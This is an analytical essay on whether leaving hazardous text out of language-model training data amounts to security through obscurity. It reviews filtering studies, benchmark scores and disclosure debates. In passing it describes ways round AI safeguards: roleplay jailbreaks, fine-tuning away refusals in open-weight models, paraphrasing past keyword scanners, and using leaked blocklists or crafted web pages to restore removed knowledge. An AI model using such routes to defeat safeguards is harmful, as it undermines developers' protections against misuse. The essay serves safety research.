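# Safety through ignorance compared with security through obscurity: how far a language model can be made safe by leaving hazards out of its training data

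## Data filtering and the charge of security through obscurity

Pretraining data filtering removes text on a chosen hazard, such as biological weapons or computer hacking, from the data used to train a language model. The filtered model is meant to be unable to help with the hazard because it never learned about it. Security through obscurity is an older idea from computer security. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe it as the idea that hiding how a system works protects it from attack, and report that security specialists now use the phrase as a criticism. Some objections to data filtering resemble the specialists' objections to obscurity, namely that the protection breaks easily and that people trust it more than they should. Anyone judging a developer's claim that a filtered model is safe needs to know how far the resemblance goes.

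### How developers filter

Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. This adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Fine-tuning comes later, uses far less text, and can teach the model to hold a conversation or refuse certain requests, for example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove that knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. Filtering avoids this difficulty by removing hazardous text before the model trains on it.

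A filter has to sort hundreds of millions of documents, so developers first run the tests that need the least computation. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) lists the usual ones as blocklists of whole websites (one covers 4.6 million addresses), keyword matching and fixed rules. These crude tests can remove harmless text. For example, a keyword list that catches a manual for growing a pathogen will often catch a history of vaccination too, because the two share much of their vocabulary. A slower, more accurate test can recover some of the harmless text.

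O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a pipeline along these lines to remove text on biological risk. It starts from a list of about 6,000 terms that seldom occur outside writing on the subject, according to an article of the same name by EleutherAI, one of the research groups behind the study. Documents with fewer than two of the terms pass, and about 90% did. The simpler version of the pipeline removes the rest. The longer version sends them to a classifier, a small model that sorts hazardous documents from harmless ones, and removes only those it flags. The team ran more than 400 million documents through the pipeline, which added less than 1% to the total computation.

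Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic settled on filtering with a classifier alone in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). The classifier scores each document for harmfulness, and the team removed every document that scored above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more hazardous material but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. The team then added documents from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents.

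Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing candidate classifiers, so they had a language model write some. A large model working from written instructions did best on these, but running it over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute. When they used it as a second step alongside a smaller classifier, the finished model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than a model trained without any filtering. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A filter's accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence of how much hazardous knowledge the finished model has.

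*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a variant of the pipelines above that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents.

### Ignorance, refusal and outside controls

Suppose a developer wants nobody to get the recipe for Tarnwick pudding, an invented dish, from its models. For one model, it deletes every document that mentions the pudding from the training data. This model still has general knowledge of eggs, sugar and ovens, but if someone asks for the recipe, it can only guess, probably badly. Filtering is a capability safeguard, which differs from other safeguards because it makes the model unable to help.

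The developer trains another model on all the data, including the recipe, and then fine-tunes it to decline any request about the pudding. Refusal training like this is a dispositional safeguard, because it leaves the recipe in the weights but trains the model not to give it. The developer can also put controls around either model, called deployment safeguards, such as a program that scans questions and answers for the word "Tarnwick" or staff who close the accounts of people who keep asking.

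A user may get the recipe out of the refusing model with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a safeguard, such as a request for a play in which a cook reads the recipe aloud. The scanner works only while users have to go through the developer's service. Neither jailbreaking nor avoiding the scanner helps much against the filtered model, which hasn't learned the recipe. But a user with a cookbook can paste the recipe into the conversation or fine-tune the model on it, and a model trained thoroughly on other puddings may produce the recipe from only a hint.

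Interest in filtering grew out of the weaknesses of refusal training. Users can often bypass the training that makes models refuse questions about hazardous knowledge, according to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. EleutherAI takes the long record of jailbreaks as a sign that refusal training and input filters are fragile, because they suppress knowledge without removing it. It gives the example of a model that does not know how to build a bomb, which is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to build one, even if it never refuses.

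The argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can switch off any control outside the model and train away its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. The developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same view from a computer security perspective. It argues that an adversary can strip safety training from public weights with few resources, and that nobody can enforce an output filter on someone else's machine.

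Adversarial fine-tuning is further training meant to undo a safeguard or restore a removed capability, and a safeguard's tamper resistance is how much of this training it can withstand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues drew attention to filtering because their filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Companies have since adopted the method. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it plans to publish, as The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

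### The charge in three claims

The charge that data filtering is security through obscurity combines three claims: the protection is brittle, it gives false assurance, and it leads developers to relax the model's dispositional safeguards. Each claim needs separate evidence, and any one could be true while the others are false.

The technical claim is that filtering is brittle, and it has the most published support. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) test it on Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left out the viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of the missing viruses and held back one closely related species. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on a single graphics processor, the model had learned enough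 from the related viruses to predict the held-back species as well as it predicted harmless sequences. They conclude that filtering faces serious difficulties "as a standalone procedure".

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has made this point to policymakers. Its *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* cites the first Evo model, to which users have already restored the excluded viral data by fine-tuning. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes the milder claim that filtering biological models slows or deters adversaries without blocking them.

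These three criticisms concern models of genes and proteins and do not automatically apply to language models. An ability that a model recovers quickly is also not necessarily dangerous. Wei, Siegel and Henderson add in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects correlate with laboratory results at only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, far too low for reliable malicious use.

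Data filtering has had mixed results in language models. Casper and colleagues cite several cases where it reduced knowledge of biological risk and one, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, where it failed. They suggest that results may depend on details of the filter that developers seldom publish. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the reasoning behind the successes. They argue that a model's lack of information does not by itself guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to add it.

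People who hear that a model has been filtered may believe it is safer than it is. Hall and colleagues give this kind of false assurance as one of the main reasons security through obscurity has a bad name. They say that relying on obscurity is risky at best, and at worst creates a false sense of security. Wei and colleagues raise the same concern about filtering when they ask policymakers and developers to stay aware of its limits.

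Public statements give the worry some support. In a University of Oxford news release (2025), Stephen Casper, a co-author of the *Deep Ignorance* study, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". EleutherAI gave a more guarded account of the same experiments, in which the filtered models' scores rose with further training but stayed below the unfiltered model's. The researchers did not expect filtering to hold against an unlimited supply of good data. In a later paper, Casper goes further and accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

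A summary figure can also mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. Chen and colleagues report that filtering cut performance on a test of weapons-related knowledge by 33%. The test is multiple-choice, and guessing alone would score 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model had beaten chance. Chen and colleagues state all of this clearly, so a reader can check it. Outsiders often have less information. When EleutherAI published its article, it complained that the model providers who reported filtering for safety didn't describe their methods or say how much data they removed, and gave no precise measure of the effect.

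The claim about relaxed safeguards is that a company that believes its model cannot do the harm may spend less on teaching it to refuse or on monitoring its use. This would be a case of risk compensation, in which people take less care because they believe a protection is in place. Critics make a similar point when they warn against depending on filtering alone, but their warning is not evidence that any developer has cut back. Settling the question would require a record of what developers did with their other safeguards after they began to filter, which experiments on a model's weights cannot provide.

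Filtering might also weaken refusals even if a developer puts as much effort into them as before. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the possibility that a model has to know about a hazard to respond to it properly, for instance by refusing. Earlier work on offensive language suggests this too, since models trained on less toxic text produced less of it but were harder to align on toxic queries. Similarly, a model that has never been trained on text about Tarnwick pudding may not recognise that it should decline a request for "the burnt-crust pudding they make up at Tarnwick".

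### The reply, and the word "obscurity"

Defenders of filtering answer that they always meant it to be part of defense in depth, the use of several safeguards so that the failure of one does not cause harm. EleutherAI recommends this because of a weakness it found in its own filtered models, which did much better on biological questions once the relevant text was in the prompt. It claims only that filtering makes models resistant to tampering, which it hopes will be enough against people who lack good data. Many of the critics agree with using several safeguards; Wei and colleagues call filtering a useful first step and ask for further protections. The two sides still dispute how much protection the filter itself has to provide, which depends on where the model runs. A developer running the model on its own servers can combine the filter with refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring.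 When a stranger runs the model on their own computer, the developer's classifiers and monitoring are gone and the refusals may be too, which can leave the filter as the last safeguard.

None of these critics calls data filtering obscurity. The comparison is an analogy drawn from their criticisms, and it conflicts in one respect with current usage. In their review of the field, Rosati and colleagues use "obscure" to describe safety measures that cover up a harmful capability but leave the underlying information in place, and they present filtering as one response to that problem. Their use of the word therefore fits refusal training rather than filtering.

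Zingg and colleagues argue that lessons from software security may need adjusting before they apply to language models. These lessons include Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. People wrote software to be read and edited, and can fix a fault once they find it, but no one can read a language model's behaviour off its weights or patch it simply and robustly. Hall and colleagues note that hiding a design can make an attacker's work harder, and that some specialists use the phrase "security by obscurity" only for systems in which hiding is the main protection.

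## Deciding whether a filtered model relies on obscurity

### The case against secret designs

The objection to obscurity began with military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over the telegraph. Armies were sending far more messages than before, and the enemy could capture the large codebooks that protected those messages. One requirement, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. With a cipher that meets both requirements, an army has only a short key to protect, which it can replace if the enemy learns it.

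The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", which became known as Shannon's maxim. He argued that designers should assume this even though codebreakers often don't know which system they face, because the enemy will probably find out eventually. He also pointed out that uncertainty about the system can count as part of the key. For example, if a codebreaker knows only that a message uses one of three types of cipher, each with the same number of keys, trying all three makes the search three times as long. Hiding the type of cipher gives some protection, but less than adding one random letter to a password, which multiplies the number of guesses by 26.

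Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea to computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of open design, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* (2005), is that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on "the ignorance of potential attackers". Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it for themselves.

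The simplest reason specialists give for distrusting a secret design is that it tends to leak. Someone can bribe or threaten the staff who know it, or capture a device and take it apart. An attacker with a copy of a program can run it under a debugger and watch what it does. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalled a former official of the US National Security Agency telling him that its computer security centre assumed serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin.

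A leaked design is also hard to replace. Choosing a new key takes moments, but someone has to design, test and distribute a new cipher, and replace the hardware too if the old cipher is built into it.

A flaw in a secret cipher can expose every telephone or radio that contains it, while a stolen password usually opens only one account. The GSM standard for mobile phones and the TETRA standard for two-way radio both relied on secret ciphers, and researchers eventually broke parts of each.

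Secrecy also keeps out reviewers who might have found the flaw earlier. In 1851 the locksmith Alfred Hobbs showed the public how to pick the most advanced locks of the day. When people worried that he was helping criminals, he answered that criminals already knew far more about locks than he could teach them. Cryptographers now largely agree with him. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) cites the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government chose through an open process that published the tests and analyses behind the choice. The National Security Agency resisted open designs for decades but now uses this cipher for classified information.

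Most of this case comes from experience. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, say they know of no earlier work that tested it rigorously, and they offer a mathematical model of one part of it. In the model, hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Honest hackers report flaws so that the owner can fix them, while malicious hackers exploit or sell them. Closed systems are harder to examine than open ones. Malicious hackers are more willing to search closed systems because they usually stand to gain more from a flaw, while honest hackers tend to choose open ones.

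Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The number need not be large, since if five hackers on average target a system, the chance that nobody targets it is below 1%. The result depends on the simplifying assumptions that at least some honest hackers can examine open systems at no cost and that an honest report leads to a repair. The second assumption is hard to meet for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

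### When hiding a design helps

Hiding a design can still be useful as an extra layer of security. Hall and colleagues describe an owner who installs the best protections available and then keeps quiet about them. If attackers work out how the system operates, the protections still work. Governments that keep their military ciphers secret may be doing the same.

Hiding a machine learning model's design makes attacks harder but does not stop an attacker who adapts. Attackers can often make a model misclassify an image by changing the image slightly, and they find the right change by measuring how the model's output responds to each small adjustment. Some defences hide this information. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that attackers get round these defences by building a substitute for the hidden model, finding inputs that fool it, and trying those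 inputs on the original. This often succeeds because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tries to explain why computer specialists distrust secrecy while soldiers are taught that loose lips sink ships. He asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and defenders. The owner should publish information that helps defenders much more, such as the code of open-source software, and conceal information that helps attackers much more, such as the location of a minefield. If disclosure would help both sides, the owner should share the information with selected defenders. Disclosure makes little difference when it helps neither side, because the information is already public.

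Swire adds that secrecy works best against a first attack. A soldier who walks into a hidden minefield may not get a second chance, but a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from each failure. Open-weight models are an extreme case of repeated attack, because an attacker can experiment on a private copy indefinitely without the developer noticing. A developer that hosts the model itself can watch for repeated attempts and close the account. A model's weaknesses should therefore stay secret longer if it is hosted than if anyone can download it.

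### Work factor

Few protections are impossible to defeat, so it helps to consider a protection's work factor, which is the effort needed to defeat it compared with the attacker's resources. Even Kerckhoffs required only that a cipher be unbreakable in practice, not that it be mathematically unbreakable.

A four-letter password shows why the comparison matters. With 26 choices for each letter, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords. Someone typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without a break to try them all, while a program making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second. The password may therefore be adequate against the typist but is useless against the program. The same program would need more than two days to try every eight-letter password.

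Counting the possibilities measures only the work needed for the slowest attack, which is to try them all. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Yet people solve these ciphers as newspaper puzzles by guessing from the most common letters and shortest words. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of the message usually contain enough information to determine the solution. He treated the work of finding it separately, and noted that two ciphers with keys of the same size can require very different amounts of work.

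Work factor is harder to estimate when the attacker isn't guessing a password or key. Smith explains that attackers in the 1970s often broke into computers by finding flaws, apparently without systematic guessing, which led Saltzer and Schroeder to doubt how well the concept suited computers. Specialists have since applied it to more kinds of attack, but Smith warns that the results are often hard to compare. For example, searching a network for a vulnerable machine takes a different kind of effort from guessing an encryption key. An attacker who can do either will choose the easier one, so making one route difficult gives little protection if another is easy.

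### What a fully informed attacker still lacks

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests testing a filtered model by telling the attacker everything about the protection and seeing what they still need. For the model that never saw a recipe for Tarnwick pudding, this would mean imagining that its developer's files have leaked.

The attacker first reads the pretraining filter's code. This doesn't help much, because the filter ran before training and doesn't check users' requests, so it loses no protection when its rules become public. A scanner on the developer's website does lose some, because someone who learns that it looks for the word "Tarnwick" can ask for "the burnt-crust pudding" instead.

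The attacker then reads the developer's list of filtered topics and terms, which may reveal a gap. If the list omits an old regional name for the pudding, the model may have trained on a few recipes that use that name, and the attacker now knows what to ask. The leak made those recipes easier to find, but the filter had already failed to remove them. If the developer was counting on nobody discovering the gap, that part of its safety case did rely on obscurity.

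Finally, the attacker gets the filtered model's weights. Unlike the refusing model's weights, they do not contain the recipe, except for any parts that slipped through the filter or that the model can work out from other puddings. The attacker has to find the recipe elsewhere and then get the model to use it.

Filtering can still work when its design is fully public, so in the strict sense it is not security through obscurity. Under the principle of open design, a system's security should not depend on attackers being ignorant of how it works. Filtering depends instead on the model lacking knowledge of a subject, and explaining the filter to an attacker does not give the model that knowledge.

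This conclusion is about the removed knowledge, and it holds whether or not the developer publishes the filter. Whether a filter is published also doesn't show how good it is. If the developer keeps both the filter and its test results secret, customers have to take its word that the knowledge is gone. Their confidence may be misplaced even though the protection does not depend on secrecy.

The knowledge that developers remove from training data lacks the properties that make the key that Kerckhoffs wanted to protect useful. It is usually not secret, because it is available in libraries and scientific journals. Developers also cannot change it after a leak, as the owner of a key can, because the biology of a virus stays the same after someone finds a paper on it.

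A key also separates the people who should have access from those who should not. Shannon observed that a cipher with only one possible setting gives no secrecy, because the intended reader and the codebreaker have the same information. A filtered model likewise has no built-in way to let a vaccine researcher use the missing knowledge while keeping a terrorist out, so both have to bring that knowledge from somewhere else.

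Some removed knowledge is secret, such as unpublished research that reached the web by accident. Filtering helps keep it secret, but other people still have to keep it secret as well. If they fail, an attacker can give the leaked text to the model.

The protection that remains is usually a work factor, the effort an attack requires. The attacker has to find suitable documents, recognise which ones are accurate, and turn them into training data or a prompt. Fine-tuning also takes computing power and some skill. The fine-tuning tests in *Deep Ignorance* measure only part of this effort. An attacker may also have an easier option, such as downloading an equally capable unfiltered model.

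The work factor will vary between attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that published research gives the most help to attackers who can apply it but could not have discovered it. Similar reasoning suggests that filtering makes the most difference to people who could follow a model's instructions but could not assemble them from the literature. An expert may already know what the filter removed, and a complete beginner may be unable to carry out the instructions even if an unfiltered model provides them.

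A developer still relies on obscurity if it argues that its model is safe because attackers will not know which papers to collect or how to fine-tune a model. Many attackers may not know these things, but Shannon's advice is to expect them to learn. The argument would be stronger if it stated how much effort and money an attack would take for someone who already knows what to do.

### Where the comparison holds

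Filtering does share some of the practical weaknesses of a secret design. If a developer discovers that its filter missed an important set of documents, it has to retrain the model or attempt unlearning, which is harder than changing a password.

One successful attack can also give many users access to the missing knowledge. The person who restores that knowledge to an open-weight model may spend weeks collecting documents and adjusting the training. If they then publish the altered weights, others only need to download them, so the work factor can be much lower for everyone after the first attacker. An attacker may also share a useful set of documents for a hosted model, but the developer can respond by changing its deployment safeguards.

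| Point of comparison | Does the analogy hold? | Reason | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers learn how the protection works | No, unless the filter left gaps | The filter's rules do not contain the removed knowledge | A leak of the filter is not in itself a failure of the model |
| Attackers obtain the weights | No, if the knowledge is really missing | The weights cannot reveal what the model never learned | Someone has to test the finished model as well as the filter |
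| Protection depends on a replaceable secret | Partly | The removed knowledge is usually public and the developer cannot change it | Filtering adds a cost for attackers and does not work as a lock |
| A failure is expensive to repair | Yes | A better filter needs a new training run | Developers need to look for gaps before release |
| One break affects many copies | Yes, for open-weight models | Attackers can share a model after restoring the knowledge | The cost to later users may be close to zero |
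| Outsiders cannot review the protection | Only if the developer withholds the details | A filter can work whether or not it is public | Customers should ask for the method and test results |

### Publishing the filter and its blocklist

If filtering does not depend on keeping the filter secret, developers have less reason to hide it. Outsiders could look for terms missing from the blocklist and for harmless documents it removes. Other developers could reuse the filter, and customers could check whether it covers the hazards they care about. Park and Park's argument also supports openness, since secrecy may discourage honest researchers more than malicious ones. Their definition of an open system includes promises not to sue researchers and payments for reporting flaws, so a developer can invite scrutiny of its filtered model even if it keeps part of the blocklist private.

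Shevlane and Dafoe are more cautious about applying this lesson to AI. They trace the debate to 2019, when OpenAI delayed publishing the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it to mass-produce convincing text. Researchers who favoured publication borrowed arguments from computer security, including the claim that security through obscurity does not work. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that disclosure suits software unusually well, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users over the internet, and the patch removes the flaw completely.

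They contrast this with a weakness in the locks of large buildings, where one master key opens every door. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key from any ordinary key, and said the only complete remedy was to replace the system. A gap in the filter of an open-weight model is more like the weakness in the locks. Publishing the gap may help the developer improve its next model, but existing copies will still have it. With a hosted model, the developer could add another safeguard while it trains a replacement.

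The blocklist may also be useful to attackers for reasons unrelated to the model. A long list of specialised terms could show a beginner what to search for, especially if the developer ranks them by how strongly they indicate danger. The list of removed documents would be worse, because it could serve as a reading list or as training data for restoring the knowledge to a model. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can exploit defensive information, for example by studying a detection system to learn how to avoid it. A developer that uses the same blocklist to scan users' questions faces this risk. Someone might also write web pages that avoid the listed terms, hoping that a future model will train on those pages.

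Swire's two questions suggest treating these materials differently. There is a strong case for publishing a description of the method, the amount of text removed and the results of tests on the finished model, because these would help reviewers a great deal and attackers very little. The list of removed documents would mainly help attackers, and most reviewers could do without it. The blocklist falls in between. A list of terms from an introductory textbook would reveal almost nothing, but one compiled by experts to single out the most dangerous techniques could be a useful guide to attackers.

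Developers could show a sensitive blocklist to selected reviewers without publishing it. Hall and colleagues describe a similar compromise in computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately and publish it after the owner has had time to fix it. They also note that security through transparency does not require an owner to disclose every detail. Reviewers could publish how many important terms the list missed and how they tested the list, without printing the terms. The public would have a second opinion on the filter but would still have to trust the reviewers.

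A developer's reason for not publishing its blocklist can help show whether its model relies on obscurity. The developer may say that the list would direct people to dangerous research, which is consistent with the model lacking the hazardous knowledge. If it says that anyone who saw the list could extract that knowledge from the model, then some of the knowledge is still there, and the developer is relying on obscurity to protect it.

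## Checking that the knowledge is missing

A filtered model can do badly on a test of the removed subject for reasons unrelated to the filter. It may know the subject but have learned to refuse such questions, it may be too small to have learned the subject even from the full data, or it may never have seen a multiple-choice question. An assessor has to rule these out before attributing a low score to the filter.

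The best check is to compare the filtered model with a twin, a model of the same size and design trained for just as long on the unfiltered data. If the twin passes a test of the hazardous knowledge that the filtered model fails, and the two do equally well on other subjects, the missing documents are the likely cause. If both fail, the test cannot show what the filter did. A twin costs about as much to train as the filtered model, which helps explain why published comparisons use fairly small models.

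A low test score doesn't rule out hidden knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. The circuit-broken models scored lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, but circuit breaking had only blocked access to the knowledge. Extra training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid it, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

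### The *Deep Ignorance* models

Each of the study's models has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in a final phase called annealing, came from more web pages, scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and worked questions and answers. The researchers chose a mixture rich in science so that the filters would have material to remove and the unfiltered model would do well on a biological test.

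The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter added the classifier in the second phase, so it removed only 4.96% there. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, to keep the number of training tokens the same for every model.

For the test, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a public benchmark called Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Subject experts wrote its 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons, such as the genetic engineering of viruses. The questions cover facts that are harmless enough to publish, as a stand-in for knowledge that is too dangerous to include.

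### When the longest answer wins

People can often answer multiple-choice questions on subjects they know nothing about. Suppose a test asks what gives Tarnwick pudding its crust, and the options are steaming, chilling, stirring, and holding the pudding under a hot grill until the sugar darkens. Most people would choose the grill, because question writers tend to put more detail into the right answer. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

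Neither filtered model did as well as this rule. On the full benchmark, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the strongly filtered model 39.9% and the weakly filtered model 41.2%. A customer who saw only the 39.9% score could not tell how much of it came from leftover knowledge and how much from shortcuts like answer length.

The researchers therefore made two corrected tests. For one, they gave three other language models only the four answer choices for each question, and the models still scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three got right and kept the other 868.

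The other test, called cloze, never shows the model the options together, so the model can't compare them. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076.

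| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected multiple choice (chance 25%) | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Cloze (chance 25%) | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, questions on 57 general subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Scores on the general tests hardly changed, apart from an unexplained seven-point rise for the weakly filtered model on one reading test. Filtering therefore did not make the models less capable in general.

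The two biological tests give different estimates of how much knowledge the filters removed. On the cloze test, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance, the strongly filtered model scored 7.6 points lower than the unfiltered one, and the weakly filtered model scored 9 points lower. A developer could truthfully report that filtering removed all of the measured knowledge, or about half of it, depending on which test it chose.

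Some of the difference probably comes from shortcuts that survived the correction, because a question stayed in the test if even one of the three models failed to guess it. Subtracting the 405 dropped questions from each model's total shows that the model that guessed best still got about 34% of the remaining ones right without seeing the question. The filtered models scored close to that when they could see the question. That model was much larger than the filtered ones, so the comparison is loose, but the filtered models could have scored 34% or 35% without knowing much biology.

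The cloze test has the opposite weakness, because it may miss knowledge that a model would show if it could see the options. Even the unfiltered model beat chance by only 11 points, so a score at chance is weaker evidence of ignorance than it would be on an easier test.

On a multiple-choice test with 868 questions, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The strong filter's slightly worse result on this test is therefore no reason to prefer the weak filter.

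*Deep Ignorance* also checked whether the filters had removed so many exam-style documents that the models were unfamiliar with the test format. The researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the biological questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered model's lower score.

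Another experiment showed that a model's score can rise without any new knowledge. The researchers had a language model rewrite papers on biological threats so that the facts were wrong, then trained the filtered models on them. They expected this to reduce the models' knowledge further, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when false, helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

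One attempt to draw out hidden knowledge altered the models' internal signals directly. It was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test but failed on the cloze test. If it had uncovered suppressed facts, it should have helped on both, so the researchers think the attack may have worked through a general trick for multiple-choice questions.

### Working through Anthropic's 33%

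The 33% cut that Chen and colleagues reported on weapons questions is the fall in the model's margin over chance, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The number of correct answers fell by only 8.6%.

Subtracting chance is reasonable, since no filter can remove the marks a model gets by guessing. But the unfiltered model scored only a little above chance. Suppose each model learned the answers to some questions and guessed the rest at random. Then the unfiltered model's score of 33.7% implies that it had learned about 12 answers in every 100, and the filtered model's 30.8% implies about 8. Under this simple assumption, the filter removed about four answers in 100 and left about eight.

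Each score also has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the true cut could be as low as about 25% if the errors all favoured the filter, or as high as about 41% if they all went against it. The filter very likely had some effect, but the 33% figure is imprecise.

The 33% figure also comes from a single filter setting, a threshold of 0.939, among the range of thresholds for which Chen and colleagues plotted results. At that setting they found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, harmless chemistry and biology, prose, code or mathematics, although the mathematics results varied between thresholds. They describe the models only as medium-sized, so it is unclear how the result would carry over to a model of known size.

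The two studies share a weakness in how they chose what to remove. *Deep Ignorance* took its blocklist from a collection of papers that includes the ones experts used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. Chen and colleagues used answers to WMDP questions as the harmful documents in their synthetic test set, then tested the finished model on WMDP questions too. Because each filter was developed using material related to the test, it may have removed the facts the benchmark covers more thoroughly than other facts that would be just as useful to an attacker.

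The blocklist's test results have the same limitation. It caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but nearly all of those documents were papers from the same collection or rewritten versions of them. The web also contains forum posts, lecture notes and translations, and the test gives little indication of how many of those the blocklist missed.

### Removing tokens

Removing whole documents is a crude way to filter training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead, to try to keep medical knowledge out of small models while leaving biology in. They used medicine because models of this size know too little about real hazards for a test to detect the removal of that knowledge.

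In one study's training data, medical text was scattered widely, and only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. A document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting whole documents would therefore discard much harmless text and still leave medical phrases elsewhere. Models can learn from such small fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English web pages.

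Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. With masking, the model reads a medical word as part of the sentence, but training doesn't adjust the weights to predict it. With removal, a blank marker replaces the word, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about the masked words from their surroundings. Removal prevents this but leaves holes in the text.

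Their best-known result is that removal caused a 7,000-fold loss of compute efficiency in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text and found that an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the computation to do equally well. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

Prediction improves slowly as training computation grows, so a small difference in prediction corresponds to a large difference in computation. The 7,000-fold figure therefore does not mean that the model is 7,000 times worse at medicine. Nor does it mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computation to restore the knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's prediction error is proportional to its training computation raised to the power of −0.05. Cutting the computation 30-fold, the figure for document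 filtering, would raise the error by 19%. Cutting it 7,000-fold, the figure for token removal, would raise the error by 56%. Measured by error, token removal would still have a much larger effect than document filtering, but about three times as large rather than more than 200 times.

The figure of 7,000 also appears to depend on extending a trend line below the smallest model that Rathi and Radford trained, which makes it a rough estimate. Their models run from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the amount of data grows in proportion, so the largest used roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any of them.

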